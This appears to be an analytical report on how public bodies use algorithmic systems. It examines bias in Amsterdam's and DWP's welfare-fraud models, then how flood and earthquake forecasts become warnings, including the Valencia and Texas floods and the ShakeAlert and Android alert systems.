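The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and foreigners seemingly less often than people with only Dutch nationality. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

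The city then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for the rest. The model was then retrained on data in which non-Western applicants had, in effect, made fewer mistakes.

This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false-alarm rate, and the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false-alarm rate than other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, and that gap grew too.

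Equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The city changed the weights without giving the model any better information about who had made a mistake.

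In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months, this time with real consequences. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August, while the register entry gives April–July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

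The model also failed at its main task. The city investigated more people, and was about as likely to find something worth investigating as it had been under the caseworkers. This evidence is weaker than it could have been because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, and applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. A better design would have had caseworkers keep screening a random share of applications.

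Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would be consistent with training data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected once the mix of applicants changed, and chance could have played a part because the test lasted only three months. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

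Someone who read only the city's register entry would not learn why the city stopped using Smart Check. The entry lists the model as "Out of use", with an end date of September 2023. Yet the city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The fairness claim does match the results on the old applications. The entry refers to the pilot's evaluation as still to come, so the city probably wrote the text before the evaluation and never revised it.

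The journalists' analysis is limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and gave them totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its own bias report, although the overall results agree. Even so, Amsterdam tested far more than Rotterdam did, and it stopped when the results were bad. Without the pilot, the city would have had good reason to believe that reweighting had worked.

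### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

DWP's published tests of its advances model compare how often the model refers each group with how often an employee then refuses the payment. DWP regards the result as good if both figures are higher, or both lower, than for the comparison group. The model failed this test for claimants aged 55 to 65. It referred them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal.

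Whether the model treats non-UK nationals and UK nationals alike again depends on the measure. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and employees refused payment on about the same share of referred claims in both groups. The model therefore treats the groups alike by precision but not by Amsterdam's measure, because a non-UK national who asks for an advance is more than twice as likely to be referred by mistake. DWP treated the difference in referrals as a reason to retrain the model.

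DWP's consistency test is also too easy to pass. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, but referrals of couples were only 0.24 times as likely to end in refusal. The model is therefore probably referring too many couples, yet DWP counts this as a good outcome because both figures are below one.

As in Amsterdam, leaving a variable out of the model does not rule out unequal results. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP and saw confidential material. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and closes the case. The higher referral rate is compatible with this finding, since other inputs can be correlated with nationality. DWP could not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the referred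 claimants had answered its equality questions.

DWP bases its claim of roughly threefold effectiveness (2.9) on a control sample that combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed two, because half the sample would come from the same high-risk group as the model's referrals. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. Civil Service World reports that, despite this ratio, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that DWP credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

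The department is now testing machine learning on a much larger task. Targeted Case Review, which began in 2022, re-examines Universal Credit claims to find mistakes in what people receive. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that DWP reviews over a million awards a year, and that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes including documents several years old, or risk losing the benefit. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records a minister telling Parliament in December 2024 that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select these cases. But by 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department had confirmed that it was testing a model that picks claims for review, while staff continue to decide the outcome.

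The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people go through the process for nothing. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, an official audit report on DWP, similarly reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, when DWP had expected 24%.

The lab also warns that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures for the advances model support this for age and nationality but not for illness. The model referred people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others, though DWP cautions that reported illness is not the same as legal disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 did find a disparity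 related to disability. None of these results shows how the new model will behave, because it selects different claims for a different purpose.

The 21% figure counts against the selection method used before the model, and it could support the case for the trial. A million reviews at that rate would find 210,000 incorrect claims. If a model raised the rate to 30%, DWP could find as many with 700,000 reviews, and 300,000 fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. DWP similarly argues that better analysis helps it prioritize cases and reduce incorrect payments, and says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

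But we cannot tell from the 21% figure whether the old method was any better than choosing at random. The overpayment rate of 8.5% is a share of money, whereas 21% is a share of reviewed claims. If the average wrong claim were overpaid by 40% of its value, and wrong claims were otherwise average in size, 8.5% of the money would correspond to about 21% of all claims. Random reviews would then have found just as many errors.

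DWP already checks a random sample of Universal Credit claims every year to estimate fraud and error, so it could test whether the model does better than random selection. It could compare the share of incorrect claims in that sample with the share among claims the model selects. It could also compare the money involved, because a model can reach a high precision by finding many trivial mistakes. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, has said that it will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. If the model is only expected to beat 21%, it could do so without being much better than random selection.

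## Turning a hazard forecast into a public warning

A flood forecast has to pass through several organizations before it helps anyone, whereas a fraud score usually stays inside one department. A delay at any of these organizations leaves less time to act. Forecasters use measurements of rain, rivers and tides to predict the weather and water levels. Someone then estimates which streets will flood and how badly. An official with the legal power to issue warnings decides whether to warn people and what to tell them. If a warning goes out, each person who receives it decides whether to move.

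Computers do much of the work in the first two steps, although forecasters still choose between models. People do nearly all of the rest, except in systems such as earthquake alerts, where there is no time to consult anyone.

Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland in January 2025, shows why estimating impact is a separate step from forecasting the hazard. According to The Irish Times' *Irish cities would have flooded badly* (2026), the wind and low pressure pushed an extra 2.6 meters of water into Galway Port, a larger surge than any the engineer Indiana Olbert could find in 20 years of tide records. But the surge came on an outgoing neap tide, one of the weaker tides of the month, and the city's defenses could handle the total. At high water on a spring tide, the level would have been nearly six meters, and the sea could have flooded much of the center. So even a perfect forecast of the surge would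 not have been enough for the council to decide whether to close Flood Street.

The economist Thomas McDermott, who leads a flood forecasting project with Olbert, told the paper that good forecasts exist for the separate factors that cause a flood but not for their combination. A council official facing a storm may have dozens of browser tabs open, from the national weather service Met Éireann, foreign weather models and the Marine Institute. She interprets them using local knowledge, which the council loses if she changes jobs. Met Éireann's forecasting center does send councils flood guidance, and The Clare Herald's *Met Éireann launches flood forecasting resource* describes the weather service's new public maps, which cover the next three days. The maps show possible flooding by county and coastal area, which is too coarse for deciding which road to close.

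Communicating a warning to the public can go wrong even when the forecast is good. Hezron Ochiel, writing in the Mail & Guardian (2026), describes asking chatbots for urgent flood advice as if from families in six African countries. Most of the 36 answers contained sensible general advice, such as moving children to higher ground. Some chatbots did badly when asked whether a warning was in force for a particular area, and older alerts sometimes looked like current ones. Ochiel calls the test small and exploratory.

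### When a warning is worth its cost

The simplest guide to when an official should act is the *cost-loss rule*. Suppose that evacuating a district costs $200,000 and that, if a flood comes, having evacuated avoids $4 million of losses. (This counts only what evacuation can prevent. The water ruins the carpets either way.) If p is the probability of a flood, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × $4 million, while evacuating costs $200,000 whatever happens. Evacuating is the better choice when

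p > C/L = 200,000/4,000,000 = 5%

where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting avoids.

Most evacuations under this rule will turn out to be unnecessary. If the district gets a 10% forecast 100 times and evacuates every time, it spends $20 million and avoids about $40 million of losses in ten floods. The other 90 evacuations are false alarms, but the official who ordered them still did her job, even if newspapers attacked her after each one.

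Cheaper actions have lower thresholds. If putting a pump crew on standby costs $5,000 and avoids $500,000 of flood damage, it is worth doing when the chance of a flood is above 1%. At 3%, the crew should get ready and the residents should stay where they are. Forecasters therefore help more by giving a probability than by giving a yes or no. The probability has to be right, though. If floods follow only 2% of forecasts of a 6% chance, each evacuation based on those forecasts costs $200,000 and avoids an average of $80,000 in damage.

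The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for a better forecast, which an official usually has. Suppose she will know by evening whether the flood is coming, but an evacuation then would avoid only half the loss. If she waits and the flood comes, she pays $200,000 for the evacuation and still loses $2 million. At a noon forecast of 6%, waiting has an expected cost of $132,000, compared with $200,000 for evacuating at once. She should evacuate at noon only if the probability of a flood is above about 9%. If a late evacuation would avoid just a quarter of the loss, that threshold falls to about 6%. How long an official can reasonably wait therefore depends on how quickly her options get worse.

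The most obvious omission from the $4 million is deaths. If evacuating would also save one life in a flood, and the district values that life at $10 million, L rises to $14 million and the threshold falls to 1.4%. An official who orders an evacuation at a 3% chance of flooding but not at 1% has implicitly put a price on a life, which many people dislike doing.

The rule also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose two streets have the same number of residents and each costs $200,000 to evacuate. If the hazard strikes, evacuating would avoid $8 million of losses on the street with expensive houses and valuables, but only $2 million on the street with cheap houses. Their thresholds are 2.5% and 10%, so at a forecast of 5% the district would evacuate only the rich street. False alarms also burden residents unequally, since a salaried resident may lose an evening while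 an hourly worker loses a shift's pay.

Trust is easier to put into the formula than to measure. Let T be the harm that a false alarm does by making people slower to respond next time. Acting now costs C plus a (1 − p) chance of T, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + T)/(L + T)

If T is $200,000, the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. This may help explain the 50% threshold for formal EFAS notifications. Sending a notification costs almost nothing, so the basic rule would put the threshold far lower, but frequent notifications may make the national services that receive them less attentive.

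### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They also found that forecasters could not expect to save lives by issuing either more or fewer warnings, since reducing missed tornadoes would increase false alarms, and vice versa, and the effects on deaths would roughly cancel out.

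Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Later researchers asked people what they did. In a 2015 survey study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. But residents' own estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it seems unlikely that people simply count false alarms and then start ignoring warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a 2019 paper by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual ratio did not predict who took shelter. If anything, people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to shelter.

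T is probably above zero in some places, but nobody has a figure that a flood service could put into the formula. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while leaving home for a flood can take a night, so the tornado results may understate how strongly people react to needless evacuations. An official who withholds a warning to protect public trust therefore gives up a benefit she can estimate, without being able to estimate how much trust she preserves.

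### Forecasting with machine learning by 2026

Machine-learning weather models find patterns in decades of past weather and run much faster than traditional models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible versions of the same cyclone.

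Hurricanes provide the best public test, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks every forecast against the storm's reconstructed path. It measures skill as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b the error of a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved. A forecast that is 30 miles out when the baseline is 100 miles out has a skill of 70%.

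NHC first used machine-learning models in its live forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the official forecast of a storm's position in the Atlantic was wrong by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. The average of DeepMind's runs was slightly more accurate than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) gives preliminary figures for the Atlantic, in which the older American global model had an average five-day error of 360 nautical miles, compared with 165 for DeepMind's model.

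DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to September 6, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than NHC's across the Atlantic and Pacific. Nearly all the strong storms in that sample were in the Pacific, because the year's only Atlantic hurricane came in October (WPTV, *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane*, 2026). DeepMind's and NHC's forecasts of wind strength were about equally accurate.

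DeepMind also claims that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which would give an extra day of warning. The developers measured this themselves on storms from 2023 and 2024, though NHC staff were among their co-authors and *Nature* published the result. In the cost-loss rule, an extra day increases L because people can move more out of the water's way.

Forecasters see the models' output before they write their own forecast, so these comparisons do not quite test one against the other. Forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, since a mayor who orders an evacuation and cancels it hours later will have trouble ordering another that night. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall but shifted from one run to the next, while the official track moved steadily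 east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. NHC's Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists use their experience to decide which models to trust and how to blend them.

A single success, such as the forecast for Hurricane Melissa, is weak evidence of a model's value. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) quotes warnings from both NHC and DeepMind against judging a model by one storm. The official track forecast issued four days before Melissa reached Jamaica in October 2025 was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, NHC's parent agency. The forecasters credited DeepMind's model with giving them more confidence that the storm would strengthen quickly.

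The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began operating its machine-learning model, AIFS, in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures that included cyclone tracks. Its forecasts of wind strength were much worse and, according to Local 10, less accurate than a simple forecast from past averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) say in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that machine-learning models persistently underestimate how strong cyclones are. Their correction cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single-run version of the model, not to the sets of many runs that forecasters prefer.

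#### Record extremes and rivers without gauges

A model that learns from past weather has no examples of weather more extreme than the existing record. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several machine-learning models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European Centre's physics model was more accurate, and the machine-learning models tended to predict values that were not extreme enough. Newer models may do better, but good average accuracy over a season is little evidence that a model will be accurate on the most extreme days, when warnings matter most.

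Flood forecasts are hard to check on rivers without gauges. Google's river forecasts cover about two billion people in 150 countries, many of whom live beside such rivers. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that their model was about as reliable five days ahead as the leading global system was on the day itself. They tested it by withholding gauge records from the model and then comparing its forecasts with those records. This is a fair method, but the rivers in the test had gauges, and rivers without them may differ.

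Flash floods in cities often happen far from any gauge. In March 2026 Google began publishing urban flash-flood forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. CoinGeek's *Google 'Groundsource' AI tool promises 24-hour flood alerts* explains that Google built the training data by having its Gemini language model extract the places and times of floods from news reports. A flood that no newspaper covered therefore looks the same in the data as a dry day, a problem much like the selective labels in welfare fraud. Google limits the forecasts to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometer, where news reports are denser. Kerr County in Texas, where a flash flood killed more than 100 people in 2025, has fewer than 20 people per square kilometer. CoinGeek gives no miss or false-alarm rates for these forecasts.

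### Valencia, October 2024

The floods around Valencia on October 29, 2024, killed 230 people. The weather service had issued a red alert, and the investigating court in Catarroja later asked the regional government how it had responded to the alert. After five months, the court was still waiting for some of the documents it had requested, according to Levante-EMV's *El juzgado de la dana requiere a Emergencias* (2026).

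The regional government can send a message called ES-Alert to every mobile phone in an area. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, took part in the coordination meeting that discussed it that evening. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, reconstructed the meeting in rulings that El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026) and Ferrer (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?*, describe:

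| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | The coordination meeting is called. |
| About 17:20 | Jorge Suárez, the deputy head of emergencies, raises the idea of a phone alert. His notebook contains a text telling people to go to higher places at once. |
| 17:45 | He reads out a proposed message. The head of the provincial fire service dislikes it, and Pradas does not adopt it. |
| 18:00 | Pradas suspends the meeting to think about the options. |
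| 18:38 | An emergency technician emails a draft telling people to stay at home. |
| 19:08 | The draft changes from "stay at home" to "avoid travel". |
| 20:11 | Phones receive the alert. |
| 20:57 | Phones receive a second alert. |

The technology caused almost none of the delay. A technician working from home took two minutes and 36 seconds to cancel one message and to validate and send the final one, and the region needed nobody's permission. The judge found that Pradas had doubted whether she could legally tell people to stay indoors, although Suárez assured her that she could. Regional president Carlos Mazón's chief of staff had pressed her not to confine the whole province. A discussion of whether to use Spanish or Valencian spelling also took time, though only minutes according to the officials.

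The judge called the alert "late and wrong". A note handwritten by Pradas, described in Levante-EMV's *La exconsellera Pradas acude al juzgado de la dana* (2026), mentions the need to go up to the first floor, but the 20:11 message left this out. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* that the judge considered staying at home the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages. If the judge is right, almost three hours of discussion produced a worse message than the one Suárez had in his notebook at the start. Catarroja's mayor, Lorena Silvent, testified that the alert reached her town while rescues were under way and that the emergency service had never called her (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*).

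Pradas's defense has changed. She first said the message was entirely a matter for the technicians, one of whom had told her about ES-Alert at about 20:00. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) describes recordings that came out in September 2025, in which she gives instructions about the text and asks to see the next message before it goes out. Her lawyers now point out that Suárez left with her notes at about 19:45 to prepare the alerts, and argue that the meeting had therefore already authorized both texts. This could move responsibility for the last 26 minutes to the staff who sent the message, but it does not explain the time between 17:20 and 19:45.

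The judge's findings come from an investigation, not a verdict. In October 2026 she wrote that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths by doing their jobs, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026). Mazón spent most of the afternoon at a restaurant. Later that month, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) described him as a "potential" suspect who has special legal protection as a regional deputy.

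### The Texas Hill Country, July 2025

In Texas, the public warning came hours before the authorities first reported flooding, but the county officials who should have acted on it were in bed. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the National Weather Service issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on July 3, 2025, for an area that included Kerr County, and predicted up to seven inches of rain in places. According to The Kerr County Lead (2026), a forecaster wrote on the service's professional messaging platform at 12:56 the next morning that merging storms over the county were worth watching. At 1:14 a.m., a flash flood warning went to cell phones. The service raised the warning to a flash flood emergency, its rarest and most serious alert, at 4:03 a.m. At Hunt, the Guadalupe River rose 22 feet in two hours.

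The county's emergency coordinator, William Thomas, was ill. According to *Kerr County emergency officials were sleeping when flood hit July 4* (Gainey, 2025), his wife woke him at 5:30 a.m. with a call from the city, after the water had already torn through Kerrville. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Rob Kelly, the elected official in charge of emergency management, was also asleep.

Thomas told state legislators that his supervisors knew he was off duty, according to CBS News' *Kerr County emergency official says he was sick and asleep*. His main defense, quoted in Newser's *Emergency Boss Admits Sleeping as Floodwaters Rose*, was that the available data gave "no clear indicator that a catastrophic flood was imminent". The state's emergency chief, Nim Kidd, similarly told reporters that no forecast had predicted the amount of rain that fell, according to OPB (2025).

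This defense has some merit. Up to 12 inches of rain fell in parts of the region, and Bose, Sharif and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* that the heaviest three hours exceeded what the area should expect once in 1,000 years. The Hill Country also gets so many flood alerts that KTVZ warns of fatigue among residents. But the defense mostly concerns what officials could have known on July 3. After 1:14 a.m. on July 4, a warning was in effect, and the county needed someone awake to read it. A flood watch in a place known as "Flash Flood Alley" would justify paying one person to stay up even if the chance of disaster were very small.

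Two official inquiries have examined different steps between forecast and public warning. One, by the Commerce Department's inspector general, reviewed the forecasters' role in April 2026 and found uneven warnings and gaps in communication, according to Scripps News. The local forecast office had no full-time meteorologist to coordinate warnings with local officials until November 2025. Its staff told investigators that vacancies had not affected their alerts or their support for the county.

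The Texas Legislature's investigators focused on Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp where the flood killed 25 campers and two counselors. According to KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026), they found that the camp had no emergency plan that met state requirements and that its leaders had taken the counselors' phones without giving them radios. Nobody except the director, Dick Eastland, seems to have been watching the weather. He called his son for help shortly after 3 a.m., nearly two hours after the warning. FOX 4's *New report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the campers had ample time to walk to higher ground. Eastland died with 13 campers and two counselors when the water swept away his vehicle at about 3:51 a.m.

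Under the cost-loss rule, if waking the camp and walking uphill costs the equivalent of $5,000 in lost sleep and minor injuries, and would save one life valued at $10 million, it is worth doing when the probability of disaster is at least one in 2,000. A camp that followed this rule would spend several wet nights on a hill when no disaster came, and would need to have practiced the evacuation.

The investigation does not cover most of the deaths. More than 130 people died in the floods, according to Texas Public Radio's *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026), which quotes committee member Joe Moody, who objected that the legislators had not yet discussed trailer parks, rural homes or where the state had placed its rescue resources. Texas still doesn't require training for all its emergency coordinators, and a bill to change this failed (Foxhall,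 *Texas doesn't require training for all emergency coordinators*, 2026).

A better forecast could have helped in Texas on the afternoon of July 3, when the flood watch predicted much less rain than fell that night. It would have helped much less in Valencia after 17:20, because the people in the meeting already had a usable message.

### Dublin's 2026 flood pilot

Storm Chandra flooded homes and roads in Dublin in January 2026, and the city had no advance rainfall warning. On February 13, Met Éireann issued a rainfall warning for the city at 2:36 a.m., on a night when the rain was heavier than it had forecast. The city council publicly questioned the timing, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin water levels still elevated as temperatures could dip to minus 4* (2026).

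That autumn the council began piloting a machine-learning system from the firm EMR Integrated Solutions. The system looks for conditions that lead to serious floods, using ten years of data from the city's flood sensors, together with rainfall, river level, tide and weather data. Its role is advisory. According to The Irish Times, experienced staff review every alert before anyone acts, and council staff make all decisions about flood protection and public warnings. Honolulu is planning a similar system. In Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* (2026), the city's emergency director promises that an official will verify every conclusion the system produces.

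The Irish announcement gave a lead time of 13 to 21 hours, which would leave plenty of time for a review. But The Journal's *New AI warning system for flooding to be rolled out in Dublin* adds that this figure came from trials on past floods and applies to certain events that begin with rain in the mountains. That water takes hours to reach the city. Rain that falls on the city itself, as in February, will probably give much less notice. Trials on known floods also don't show how often the system would have raised an alert before an ordinary wet day.

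A council's promise of human review is most useful if it has decided who will review alerts in the middle of the night, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if they don't. The council should also log each alert, the time of its review and the decision, as well as any floods that occurred without an alert. One winter of records may still be too little to judge the system. If three serious floods occurred, a system that misses one in three on average would still catch all of them about 30% of the time.

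## Letting a forecast trigger action automatically

Some public bodies set up automatic triggers in advance so that nobody has to decide when a warning arrives. Railways use them for earthquakes because they have only seconds to act. Aid agencies have days or weeks to act before a flood or drought, but they use automatic triggers too because they expect donors and ministers to use that time badly.

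### Stopping a train before the shaking arrives

Once an earthquake has started, an early warning system predicts how hard the ground will shake in places the waves have not yet reached. It does not predict when an earthquake will start. The warning is possible because an earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves, followed by slower, stronger S-waves.

Sawaji, Sasaki and Matsubara (2013), in *The Appliance of Science*, describe how JR East, a Japanese railway company, uses the gap between an earthquake's P-wave and its slower S-wave to stop its high-speed Shinkansen trains. A seismometer near the epicenter detects the P-wave and estimates the earthquake's distance, direction and magnitude. The system then warns electrical substations wherever it expects damage. The substations cut power to the line, and the emergency brakes come on about three seconds later. A backstop also stops the trains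 if a seismometer measures an S-wave above a set level, even if the P-wave estimate was too low or never came.

JR East needed the backstop on March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the northeast coast. Teaching slides from the University of Trieste show that the first seismometer on land recorded it 17 seconds after it began. According to Sawaji and colleagues, the coastal station closest to the epicenter triggered the shutdown when it measured a strong S-wave. JR East (2011) says the station detected the earthquake 12 to 15 seconds before shaking strong enough to suspend service reached the Sendai area. A controller who took ten seconds to check the reading would have used up most of that time. Two trains on the first stretch to lose power slowed from about 270 km/h to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking. All 19 passenger trains running on the line stopped without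 derailing.

The railway has since gained more time. The Japan Times (2017) reported that data from a seafloor sensor would let the railway send the stop signal 10 to 30 seconds sooner on some sections. An upgrade in 2024 cut the average time between detecting an earthquake and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3, according to the news site Nordot. At 320 km/h, a train covers about 230 meters in the 2.6 seconds saved. The company expected the more sensitive system to cause about four extra emergency stops a year, on top of the usual 20. Delaying some passengers a few more times a year is worth it to reduce the risk of a derailment, which at that speed could kill hundreds.

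### ShakeAlert's seven seconds

ShakeAlert is the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations there, according to a New York Times article reposted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. Software estimates an earthquake's location and size and how strongly each area will shake. It sends the result to phone apps and the government's emergency text service, which alert people without waiting for anyone's approval.

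When a magnitude 4.6 earthquake struck California on April 2, 2026, ShakeAlert issued its first message after 4.9 seconds. The MyShake app took another 2.1 seconds to reach the first phone, according to Cal OES (2026), the state's emergency office. S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second. With the same delays and the same depth of about 10 km, people would get this much notice:

| Distance from the epicenter | S-waves arrive after | Notice |
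|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 4 seconds | None |
| 25 km | 8 seconds | Less than 1 second |
| 50 km | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 22 seconds |

People near an earthquake's epicenter, where shaking is usually worst, get no warning. If an official took ten seconds to confirm each alert, the radius of the zone without warning would grow from about 22 km to about 59 km, and its area would be about seven times as large.

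Waiting for more data also enlarges the zone, so the software has to act on early estimates, which are often poor. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) examines a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, which had few stations nearby. The first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and gave a magnitude of only 5.6. In June 2026 the system at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Northern California, and the alert reached people around Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, quotes the seismologist Christie Rowe, who would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

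California's thresholds reflect the same preference. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, MyShake sends an alert for a magnitude of at least 4.5 if it forecasts even weak shaking. The emergency text service requires a magnitude of 5.0 and light shaking. The recommended response to an alert is to drop, take cover and hold on, which takes a few seconds. But alerts can also wake or frighten people, and too many may lead them to turn alerts off.

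### An underestimated earthquake and an imaginary one

Many earthquake-prone countries have no dense network of seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in people's phones instead. It sends a low-level "Be Aware" alert and an urgent "Take Action" alert, which sounds even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, when many people were asleep, according to heise online's *Google*. After about seven seconds, Google's Android earthquake alert system estimated the magnitude at 4.5, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, as Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports. A magnitude 4.9 earthquake releases less than 1/20,000 of the energy of a 7.8. The system sent a low-level message to about half a million devices. bne IntelliNews' *Google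 early warning app in 2023 failed to notify 10mn* (2025) reports that it sent only 469 urgent alerts, although ten million people lived close enough to have received one, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. The system also underestimated a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day, sending 8,158 urgent alerts and almost four million low-level ones.

Google at first told the BBC that the system had worked well, according to Geographical. In a reanalysis that became public in July 2025, it blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. When engineers changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, the system produced 10 million urgent alerts and 67 million low-level ones, 9to5Google reports. This was an easy test because the engineers already knew which earthquake the software had to get right. Like Dublin's trials on past floods, it does not show how many false alarms the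 new version would raise.

A reader would not have learned of the failure from the system's summary figures. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (2025), a paper in *Science* by researchers at Google and several universities, reports an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years. The largest was the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye, which the system detected, though hardly anyone got an urgent alert. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated that Google took so long to disclose the failure. Until it did, a government that relied on Google's alerts would have believed they worked.

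ShakeAlert made the opposite mistake on December 4, 2025. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area sounded an alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, over 200 miles away, but no such earthquake had happened. ShakeAlert had previously warned too many people about real earthquakes, but its operations lead, Robert de Groot, told the public broadcaster KQED that this was its first "through and through" false alert.

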